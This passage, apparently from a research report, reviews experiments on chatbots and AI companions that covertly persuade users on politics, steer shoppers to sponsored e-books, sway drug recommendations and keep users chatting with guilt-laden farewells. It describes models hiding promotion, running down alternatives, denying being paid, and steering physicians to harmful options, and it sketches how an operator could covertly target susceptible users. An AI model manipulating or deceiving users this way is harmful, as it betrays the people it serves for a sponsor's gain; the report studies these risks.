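People who fear companions might reply that a companion would repeat its argument. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument were no more persuaded, but even the top third heard it only 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. A difference of about one exposure is weak evidence of what hearing an argument every week for a year would do.

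### A hidden instruction works better when the user raises the subject

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a test that was closer to Dana's situation. For a random half of users, they secretly told the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health, but only if the user brought the subject up. The other half got a version that gave both sides. The researchers then paid everyone to discuss social media with their assistant.

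The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. This test was not preregistered, and views on social media may be easier or harder to shift than views on basic income. But 0.17 SD is two and a half times the effect of the passing mentions on the people they reached, and the assistant hid its purpose in both cases. To persuade more strongly, the chatbot needs the subject to come up and room to argue. A hidden motive does not seem to be what makes persuasion weak.

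People who confide in a companion, as Dana does about her rent, often supply both.

### What the experiment can say about companions

In the main experiment, users who had trusted the assistant before the persuasion began moved by 0.060 SD, and the rest moved by 0.021 SD. Harari and Erickson would predict a difference in this direction, but if trust made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a third of the time (p = 0.38). The researchers also did not assign trust at random. Even if the difference is real, trusting users moved only a sixth as far as people did after one open conversation.

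Several features of the study probably made hidden persuasion look more effective than it would be in practice. Paying participants for regular use, and adding news stories and suggested topics midway, created more opportunities for persuasion. The researchers also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. They expect the effect to be even smaller on abortion or in a presidential race.

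Other features suggest the opposite. Participants had used this general assistant for only four weeks when the persuasion began, and it had none of the extra training that increased a small model's effect by half in the 2025 experiments. The consent form had also warned them that they might see persuasive information, a warning a covert sponsor would not give.

A stronger instruction would be easier to notice. The hidden arguments raised ratings of bias by only 0.12 SD, compared with 1.28 SD for the open conversation. A model trained to predict which replies people like was also used to compare 437 replies containing hidden arguments with openly persuasive replies generated for the same messages. It scored the hidden version higher in two-thirds of cases.

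It is therefore unclear how far the 0.034 SD result applies to companions. Their longer conversations about personal matters are at least as strong a reason to expect a larger effect as users' affection for them. An operator could study this in its own records by comparing how often users bring up a subject and how long they discuss it.

### One percentage point in a close election

Velez and colleagues expressed the effects as votes by treating one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. They counted neutral answers as votes against. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation changed it by 21 points.

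The interval includes zero, so the assistant may have changed no votes, but it also includes effects large enough to decide a close contest. Suppose again that a million voters all use the same assistant, and that half of them oppose a ballot measure its owner favours. If hidden arguments won over 1 percent of those 500,000 opponents, or 5,000 people, the margin would shift by 10,000 votes in the measure's favour. At the top of the interval, the shift would be 37,000 votes. At the bottom, the arguments would backfire and shift the margin 16,000 votes against the measure. In an electorate of five million, 10,000 votes is a fifth of a percentage point, which matters only when the result is very close.

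The owner might do as well by having the assistant wait for questions. If one in twenty opponents, or 25,000 people, asked it about the measure shortly before voting, and it argued with them as effectively as the open conversation did, it would win over about 5,250 of them. That is slightly more than eight weeks of hints to everyone would win over. This estimate assumes that people who ask are as easy to persuade as people in a survey. Each of the 25,000 would also have a transcript of the argument that they could show to a reporter.

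## How far paid promotion in a conversation changes what people buy

Eight weeks of hidden political persuasion by an AI assistant had little effect, partly because the assistant seldom had a natural reason to mention its subject and said little when it did. A person who asks a chatbot what to buy gives it a natural reason to mention products. When researchers instructed chatbots to promote certain e-books, 61 percent of shoppers chose one of those books, three times the share expected if they had picked at random.

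### The e-book experiments

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book, though logistical problems later led the researchers to pay them its price instead. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so these were on average no better and no worse than the rest. The researchers then compared five ways of promoting them:

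- *Search with placement* was an ordinary search page with ten results, and the two sponsored books came first.
- *Chat with placement* used a chatbot that showed five books at a time in a row the user could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, and every book kept its catalogue description.
- *Chat with persuasion* had the same display, but the model had instructions to talk the user into the sponsored book.
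- *Persuasion with a label* added a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and the word "Sponsored" beside each of them.
- *Subtle persuasion* had no label, and the model had instructions to persuade without letting the user notice.

Each person in the four chat groups talked to one of five models. Three were American (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3). The models did not differ significantly in how effective they were at selling.

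| Method | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after learning the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
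| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

The cleanest comparison is between the two chat groups without labels or secrecy instructions, because only the model's instructions differed. Persuasion added 34 percentage points. The paper's headline result is that AI nearly tripled the rate under search, but this doesn't show that a chatbot sells three times as much as an advertisement on Google. The experiment's search page had no sales copy, whereas a real search advertisement has text that the advertiser wrote and appears for queries the advertiser chose.

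The label and warning together lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may well protect some people, but they left most of the effect in place. The researchers tested the labelled and subtle versions on new participants in February 2026, a month after the other three, so this comparison is a little weaker than one between people recruited together. The labelled chatbots promoted the sponsored books as hard as the unlabelled ones did, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

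Oddly, 60 percent of the people who had read a warning and seen the labels still reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to how the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that openly announced promotion doesn't count as bias.

### Why a good position did little

Putting the sponsored book first in the chat raised its share to 26.8 percent. That is more than chance would produce, but it is only 4.4 points higher than in search, and that difference could be due to chance. The other four books were a swipe or two away and had equally full descriptions. Position helps a seller when people stop looking early, and someone choosing a novel for themselves will probably look at five covers. The software had also picked the sponsored titles at random, so the first book was no more likely than the others to fit what the person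 had asked for.

Conversation by itself was not persuasive. People who used the chatbots rated the experience higher than people who used search did (about 4.2 versus 3.8 out of 5 in the two groups with unlabelled placement), but they were no more confident that their book would suit them.

This experiment did not test a stronger form of placement, in which the chatbot names only one product. Many people who ask for a recommendation get that kind of answer.

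### Selling by neglect

The researchers also coded 1,207 conversations for eleven tactics to see how the models sold books. Models told simply to persuade praised sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often than other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. The models rarely made demonstrably false claims.

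The tactics most closely linked to a sale made the unsponsored books look worse. Chatbots that attached caveats and warnings only to unsponsored books were about 21 percentage points more likely to sell a sponsored one than chatbots that treated all books alike. The difference was about 19 points for describing unsponsored books in a flat, unappealing way, and about 12 points for tying the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. These figures are correlations, because the models chose their tactics in response to what each person said. For example, a hesitant customer may both prompt more caveats and be easier to persuade.

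Still, the pattern matches the invented example, in which Robin recommended the loan and left out the sister's spare room.

If paid promotion works largely because the chatbot neglects the alternatives, a user could counter it by making the chatbot treat every option alike. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested four short requests that users could add to a question. The most effective one cut the rate at which ten open-source models recommended sponsored products by a factor of 47, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This defence takes little effort, but it only helps people who already suspect they need it, and few people who see a companion as a friend would ask it to put its advice in a table.

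### The price of staying hidden

The subtle chatbots, which were told to hide their promotion, wrote fewer extra words about the sponsored book, tied it to the reader's tastes about half as often, and almost stopped describing the rivals flatly. They sold 20.5 points less than the chatbots that were not told to hide it, and 14.8 points less than the labelled ones. The subtle and labelled groups took part at the same time, so the comparison between them is properly randomised. It goes against the fear that hidden promotion must sell better than honest advertising, and an advertiser free to choose between the two would pick the label.

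An advertiser might not have that choice, and the company that runs the chatbot also risks losing users. About 11 percent of people reported bias even with placement alone, and the books they named were sponsored only slightly more often than random guesses would be, so this seems to be a background level of suspicion. Full-strength persuasion raised reports of bias by 10.6 percentage points over search, while subtle persuasion raised them by 3.0 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

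Suppose that every user who notices bias leaves. For each 100 shoppers, hiding the persuasion then loses the company about 20.5 sales and saves it about 7.7 users:

hiding pays if 7.7 × value of a user > 20.5 × profit on a sale

Hiding the persuasion is therefore more profitable only if a user is worth more than about 2.7 sales. If the company earns $1 on a book, that means a user worth more than $2.70. At the $40 that the lender pays Robin's operator, a user would have to be worth more than $107, and the operator would do better to sell hard and accept losing some users. The threshold is higher if some of those who notice the persuasion stay, as they did in the eight-week experiment. These rough figures suggest that secrecy suits small, frequent promotions to loyal users, which a companion could make.

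### Did people want the books?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent of each group kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced participants, since people who had merely given in would have been more likely to take the money.

This reads too much into the result. About two-thirds of participants chose $1 over a book that sold for about $7, and in a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash. It is fair to conclude only that people cared little which book they got, and cared no less about a book when a chatbot had persuaded them to choose it. The sponsor still benefits. If people kept sponsored books as readily as others, about 23 of every 100 shoppers ended up with a sponsored book after persuasion, compared with 7 after search.

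The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, though most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Among those who had kept a book, roughly one in six now gave it back, compared with about one in thirteen in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the "Sponsored" labels all along. Learning that a chatbot had tried to persuade them bothered a minority of buyers, who had evidently not learned this from the labels.

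### Advertisements woven into ordinary answers

The book shoppers knew they were shopping, but Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, put advertisements into conversations about other things. They built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests and personality from the chat, picked a product to match the topic, and worked it into the reply. They told 179 Americans that the study was about the chatbot's personality and gave them tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group used a version without advertisements, a second used a version with them, and a third used a version that also showed a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. Half of each group talked to GPT-4o and half to the older GPT-3.5.

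In the groups shown advertisements, 67 to 88 percent of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertising. One participant saw the course providers Coursera and LinkedIn Learning in the replies and assumed they were there because they were popular. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link never noticed it, and only a handful clicked it. Many more questioned the chatbot itself, and one user reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no.

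Participants rated the replies before anyone had mentioned advertising. They rated GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements highest for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, ahead of GPT-4o with no advertisements. Some people mistook the product links for references. Labelling the advertisements lowered the ratings, but helpfulness and credibility did not fall below their ratings for the version without advertisements. GPT-3.5 was clumsier, and its users felt the most negative about the products. All these rankings are uncertain because each of the six groups had only about 30 people.

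The advertisements did little harm to the model's abilities. Scores for a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, changed by less than a point on four of six standard tests and fell by about 2.5 points on general knowledge and programming. The harm appeared in the replies. For example, a teacher who asked for a cover letter got one that praised the design tool Canva and described using it for creative hobbies, which the teacher might have struggled to explain at an interview.

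When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a set of conversations, it graded the version with advertisements lower in every category, the reverse of what people had done. AI grades may be a poor guide to human preferences here. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and eight leading models made the same comparisons between answers that differed only in where the same short advertisement appeared. The models' preferences differed systematically from people's, and even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their judgments when the order of the two answers was switched.

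The human judges in that study generally disliked the positions that made an advertisement easiest to see, and when it was labelled they preferred it nearer the end of the answer. This is compatible with the high ratings that GPT-4o received two years earlier, because people comparing two versions side by side can hardly miss the advertisement, whereas many of the earlier users liked a reply without knowing that it contained one. Neither study measured purchases, so neither shows whether a well-liked advertisement leads people to buy.

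### When nobody tells the model to sell

In all the promotions so far, somebody had instructed the chatbot to favour a product. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 shows that an advertisement can sway a model without such an instruction. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 physician-written clinical cases. They placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement before some of the cases. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that, across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 percent of the time with it.

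The advertisement described the drug but never asked the model to recommend it, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a physician's summary of the study. In four combinations of model and advertisement, the share choosing the drug rose from zero to 100 percent. When models explained their choice in their own words, they repeated 53 percent of the advertisement's claims if they had picked the advertised drug, compared with 19 percent if they had picked another. Only three in ten explanations mentioned the advertisement.

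The advertisements shifted models' choices among acceptable treatments, but did not clearly lead them to recommend unproven supplements or plainly worse drugs. That is reassuring for patients' safety, but it also means that a doctor checking the answer would find nothing wrong with it.

Susceptibility varies by model. Jeannot reports rises of more than 20 points for Google's three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's, but no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test. The researchers put the advertisement directly into the model's input. If a company shows an advertisement beside an answer and the model never receives it, the advertisement can't affect the answer in this way. Whether OpenAI keeps its promise that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers therefore depends partly on what text the model receives, which users can't see on the screen.

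Models favor well-known brands even when the conversation contains no advertisement. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand every time. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a similar preference for well-known drug brands over equivalents with the same active ingredient. A well-known company may therefore get recommendations for free that a new competitor would have to pay for. A chatbot's preference for a brand is also not, on its own, evidence that anyone has paid for it.

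### Why purchases moved more than opinions

The e-book effects look much larger than the political ones, though how much larger depends on which results one compares. The basic-income experiment measured its effects as votes in a hypothetical ballot, so the two can be compared roughly in percentage points. For the e-books, the baseline is the chat with placement.

| | Full-strength persuasion | Hidden persuasion |
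|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sponsored e-book | 34 | 14 |
| Voting on basic income | 21 | 1 |

At full strength, the chatbots moved purchases less than twice as far as votes. The second column shows a much larger gap, and much of it comes from how often the subject came up. Every book shopper had asked for a recommendation, so the subtle chatbot could make its pitch each time it showed a set of books, while the political assistant had to wait until the conversation turned to something relevant.

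Asking for advice probably also makes people easier to persuade, because someone who wants a recommendation intends to use it and has less reason to argue back than someone hearing an unwelcome opinion about taxes. In a side test in the political study, a hidden slant swayed people more when the researchers had paid them to raise the subject.

The book shoppers also had no settled view of most of the 5,495 titles, and they were willing to give up their choice for a dollar. A reader choosing among five unfamiliar novels has no firm opinion to overturn, unlike a voter who has disliked a candidate for ten years. The same contrast appeared within politics, where chatbots moved opinions on a psychedelics measure much further than opinions on Donald Trump. Similarly, the drug advertisements shifted models' choices among acceptable treatments but not towards bad ones.

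The shoppers also chose immediately. To produce a sale, the persuasion only has to last until the customer presses a button, whereas the effect of a political conversation can fade by more than half within a month, long before some elections. People in the petition experiments could also act immediately, which may help explain the gains of 13 to 24 points.

None of these experiments varied the three conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each one contributes. An experiment on doctors suggests that low stakes, at least, are not essential. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians used an AI to help them decide on diagnoses and treatments for anonymised intensive-care cases in their own field. When the AI had secret instructions to steer them towards harmful options, they chose a harmful option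 in 49 percent of the targeted decisions, compared with 2 percent when the AI was helping honestly. More experienced physicians were not clearly less susceptible, and only two physicians reported suspecting that the AI was steering them.

The physicians' decisions affected no real patients, and nobody was selling anything. But the physicians knew far more about intensive care than most people know about loans or mattresses. Like the book shoppers, they had asked for help with a choice they had not yet made, which may matter more than the product's price or the buyer's knowledge.

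All of this evidence comes from chatbots that people had only just started using. The book shoppers spent about 11 minutes on the study, chose from a limited catalogue, and had agreed not to look up the books elsewhere. Outside an experiment, someone about to borrow several thousand dollars could compare rates first, and a single search might undo the chatbot's influence. Dana could do that too, but she asked Robin whether to move, not where to borrow, so she may not think to compare lenders.

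## Who is most exposed, and what targeting adds

Most results on political views and purchases are averages over randomly assigned people. A sponsor working through a companion could choose whom to approach, when, and in what words. In the best experiments, tailoring the words to the person adds little. Choosing the right person and time may add much more, but researchers have tested that far less.

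### Four kinds of targeting

Suppose the lender wants Robin, the invented companion, to recommend its loan to Dana, whose rent is going up. Robin could draw on four kinds of information:

- *Demographic group.* Dana rents and lives alone, so Robin mentions that many single renters borrow to move.
- *Personality or values.* Dana prizes her independence, so Robin presents the loan as a way to escape her landlord.
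- *Remembered conversation.* Dana said in March that she would regret staying, and Robin reminds her.
- *Present mood or need.* Robin waits for an evening when Dana is upset about the landlord's letter.

Any of this information can shape the wording of a message or determine who gets the message and when. Nearly all the experiments have tested wording.

### Age, job and party

The best-known evidence for personalisation is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). In the study, 900 people held short written debates with either GPT-4 or another participant, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human without it in 64 percent of the cases where the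 two were not equally persuasive.

That comparison mixes the effect of the data with the effect of debating a machine. Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it isolates the first effect. The original article reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds of greater agreement by 49 percent, with a confidence interval from a 3 percent fall to a 128 percent rise.

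A far larger study found a gain near the bottom of that range. In their 2025 experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising:

- They gave the model each person's starting opinion and the person's own explanation of it.
- They trained a model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They used the same information to train the system that chose among draft replies.

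Together, these methods moved people an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

The election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) suggest how personalisation can look more effective than it is. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, chatbots in the first three experiments tailored their answers to each participant's stated political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and found no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps the chatbots personalised more with people who told them more, and those people were already more willing to listen.

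### Personality and values

Studies of targeting by personality have had more favourable results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), people rated messages that matched their personality or political outlook as more persuasive, and in some cases said they would pay or donate more. In the last of the paper's four studies, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for Nike trainers and a weekend in Rome to suit the personality profiles of 297 people. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality.

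Other early studies found less benefit from tailoring messages. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested a set of political advertisements and used machine learning to pick one for each person. This beat simpler strategies by 70 percent or more in one study, but mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one personal characteristic did not help. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones, even when it used more personal attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts cautioned in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that stronger models or other methods might do better. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for customised messages on controversial issues.

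### Why the experiments disagree

Correcting the statistics removes some of the disagreement. The corrected interval from the GPT-4 debates is wide enough to include a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The debates had only 50 conversations in each of 12 conditions, too few to measure a small gain.

The studies also measured different things. Several of the favourable ones asked people how persuasive a message seemed, which can differ sharply from its effect on them. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, people found the AI's advice far more convincing than human advice but gave no more money. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that results can also depend on whether people rate each message or the system as a whole. Ninety people judged messages encouraging them to exercise, and matching a message to their personality made no difference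 to how they rated it. But people who saw more of the matched messages had a different overall impression of the system.

How much targeting adds probably also depends on how strong the untailored message is. GPT-4 had to write one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it could not make many points. The most persuasive model in the British experiments, a version of GPT-4o, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and a nurse and a plumber may find the same facts convincing. *Tailored Truths* (2025) fits this explanation. A debating chatbot that relied on personal details did worse than a fixed written argument, while one that combined personal details with made-up statistics did better.

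Tailoring can also fail. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not the first, probably because the second study's appeals fitted their readers better. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring to a trait should not help if people don't consider that trait important to who they are. A companion that has talked to Dana for eight months should make fewer such mistakes than a campaign that knows only her age and party.

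In the GPT-4 debates, the personalised AI had a clear advantage over humans on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but the advantage was not statistically significant where opinions were strong. Personalisation may therefore have more influence on choices people feel less strongly about, such as which novel to read, than on their vote for president.

### Memory and mood

There is much less evidence on remembered conversations. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, memory made little difference to how people took a chatbot's advice, although people gradually disclosed slightly more to the chatbot with memory.

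The most direct test of targeting by mood is a small experiment with a virtual-reality headset. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 people, who each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the headset secretly or openly sent the chatbot measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, and the chatbot was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the experiment.

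While the sensing was secret, it raised ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness from 2.3 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without it (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards that position in 53 percent of conversations with sensing and 26 percent of those without. After they learned about the sensing, the gap in ratings fell to 0.33 points, but there was no clear change in the effect on opinions. Because everyone learned about it at the same point, the drop in ratings might also reflect tiredness or practice.

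The experiment cannot show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly, or that the body signals were what persuaded people. The chatbot without sensing also lacked the instructions to adapt. The chatbot with sensing asked questions in 68 percent of its replies, compared with 92 percent for the one without, and its more assertive style might have been enough to persuade people. A better comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heartbeat. If it persuaded just as well, the signals would add nothing.

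Most companions can detect that a user is upset without a headset, because the user tells them. A more relevant experiment would have a companion recommend the same product either on an evening when the user is distressed or on a randomly chosen evening.

### Keeping people in the conversation

Users tell companion apps when they are about to leave, and the apps already act on that moment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. They classified 200 replies from each app.

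| App | Farewell replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app, the average was 37 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 43 percent, which these counts do not support.) Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. The audit does not show that the companies designed these replies. Some apps host characters that users create, and a model trained on romantic fiction may write clingy replies without being told to. But the apps make money from ads, subscriptions or other purchases, so most gain when people stay.

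The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 adults who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed for 42 seconds after a plea that the companion existed only for the user, and for 63 seconds after a description of it grabbing the user's arm.

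Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages after manipulative farewells in general. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed longer. Many people replied out of politeness. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, 43 percent of participants replied courteously and 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave.

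In a separate experiment, people who read the needy or coercive farewells were much more inclined to stop using the app. The "one more thing" message had no such effect, although people considered it more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Hiding the sales pitch for an e-book lost the seller many sales, but the "one more thing" message held people longest and was among the least damaging to the company's reputation.

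These experiments show that a chatbot can use the conventions of friendship to change people's behavior for its operator's benefit, but not that attachment makes people easier to keep in a conversation. The "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, and neither is long enough to form much of a bond. People also stayed only about a minute and a half longer, and nobody tried to sell them anything in that time.

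People with long relationships describe stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults with a current or former AI romantic partner, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but she began to doubt her decision while saying goodbye to her companion. A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid went back because his companions' moving faces seemed lifelike. When another woman tried to end a relationship on Character.AI, her companion threatened suicide, which frightened her badly. Another user had based that companion on a fictional character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from a company's plan to keep her on the app.

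The study also contains an accidental example of the influence a sponsor might want. A woman who felt lonely while travelling sent her AI companion a photograph of where she was. He recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant and said he had eaten there on a business trip. She later found the restaurant, although she knew the trip was made up. Nothing suggests that the restaurant paid for the recommendation. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had written publicly about their AI relationships, so their interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

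### Heavy use and susceptibility

Someone can be at greater risk because they hear more sponsored messages or because each message affects them more. If people respond equally and the effects add up, then:

influence on a person = number of messages × effect of each message

A user who hears 20 recommendations a month would then be influenced ten times as much as a user who hears two, even if both are equally gullible. The evidence on lonely people, minors and heavy users is mostly about how many messages they might hear.

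Use is very uneven. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined chats donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. Donors contributed an average of 439 messages, counting both sides of the conversation, but the median was only 47, so a few people accounted for much of the total. After excluding role-play, the study found at least one sign of overreliance, such as difficulty leaving or letting the companion make important judgments, in 63 percent of conversations from 110 adults. These signs appeared in only about a tenth of users' messages. The study also found evidence of harm in 10.5 percent of conversations.

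Letting a companion make important judgments is close to treating it as an opinion leader. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether users who do this would accept a sponsored recommendation, and people who agree to donate their chats may not be typical users.

The evidence on minors has the same gap. American surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that 12 percent of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 10 percent of adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) notes that a third of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. Companions therefore have opportunities to influence teenagers, often on subjects that matter. We can't infer from these figures how a 14-year-old responds to a sponsored suggestion, and the large political experiments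 recruited adults.

De Freitas gives a reason why some groups may be more susceptible. He argues that a companion that seems distressed appeals to people's desire to care for others, as well as their desire for comfort. Older people who have lost relatives or pets may have few others to care for, and adolescents become sensitive to social signals before their impulse control has fully developed. He predicts that farewell tactics will work better on people with stronger attachments, but leaves this for future experiments to test. His earlier experiments found no role for guilt, though the participants had only just met the companion.

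Lonely people have a reason to return to something that makes them feel heard, and De Freitas reviews experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness. To learn whether loneliness also makes people easier to persuade, researchers would have to show the same sponsored message to a random half of lonely users and a random half of other users, then compare its effect in the two groups. Intuition about who is vulnerable may be wrong. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more likely to follow the assistant's advice, even though they didn't trust it more than other participants did.

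### How a small average can hide a large effect

Eight weeks of hidden arguments in the experiment by Velez and colleagues shifted views by an average of 0.034 SD. Two very different populations could produce that figure:

| | Share of people who move | How far each of them moves (SD) | Average over everyone (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves slightly | 100% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| A few people move a lot | 5% | 0.68 | 0.034 |

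A shift of 0.68 SD would take someone from the middle of opinion to about the 75th percentile. Among a million users, 50,000 would have moved that far, but the average shift would still look harmless.

The large shifts would be hard to detect from the spread of opinions. If susceptibility were unrelated to people's starting views, the shifts would widen the spread by only about 1 percent. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a bigger difference.

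The experiment gives no evidence that such a 5 percent exists, and the effect may have been small for everyone. But the weak results for personalisation do not rule out such a group. They suggest that arguments seldom need to be tailored to the person, though some people could still be easier to persuade with any argument.

Researchers could look for these people by testing the same participants on many subjects, or by choosing a group in advance and randomising which message its members receive. An operator could find them more easily by having its companion vary product recommendations at random for a few months and tracking which users tended to follow them. It could then give sponsored advice only to those users, so the other 95 percent would see none to notice or complain about.

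## How influence through a chatbot can be bought, and what is sold today

Companies already sell advertising around chatbots on a large scale, but nearly all of what they openly sell is labelled space near an answer. No companion app has been documented selling a sponsor influence over what its characters say. Money can also affect a chatbot's answers in less visible ways, one of which American political campaigns began using in 2026. The table lists the routes from most to least visible.

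| Route | Who pays | Who receives the money | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement beside the answer | Advertiser | The chatbot's operator | A marked advertisement, apart from the answer |
| Sponsored recommendation within the answer | Advertiser | The operator | A recommendation, with or without a label |
| Chats used to choose advertisements elsewhere | Advertiser | The company that owns both the chatbot and the other service | An advertisement in another app, with no obvious link to the chat |
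| Web pages written for chatbots to repeat | Company or campaign | Consultants and writers, but not the operator | An ordinary answer, sometimes with a link to the page |
| Undisclosed instructions or training | Sponsor, or nobody if the owner acts for itself | The operator, or an employee with access | An ordinary answer |

### Labelled advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief gave the rate as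 $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion figure extrapolates from a shopping peak, so $2 billion is the better guide. That is about $1.70 a year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users, though many of them pay for a plan without advertisements.

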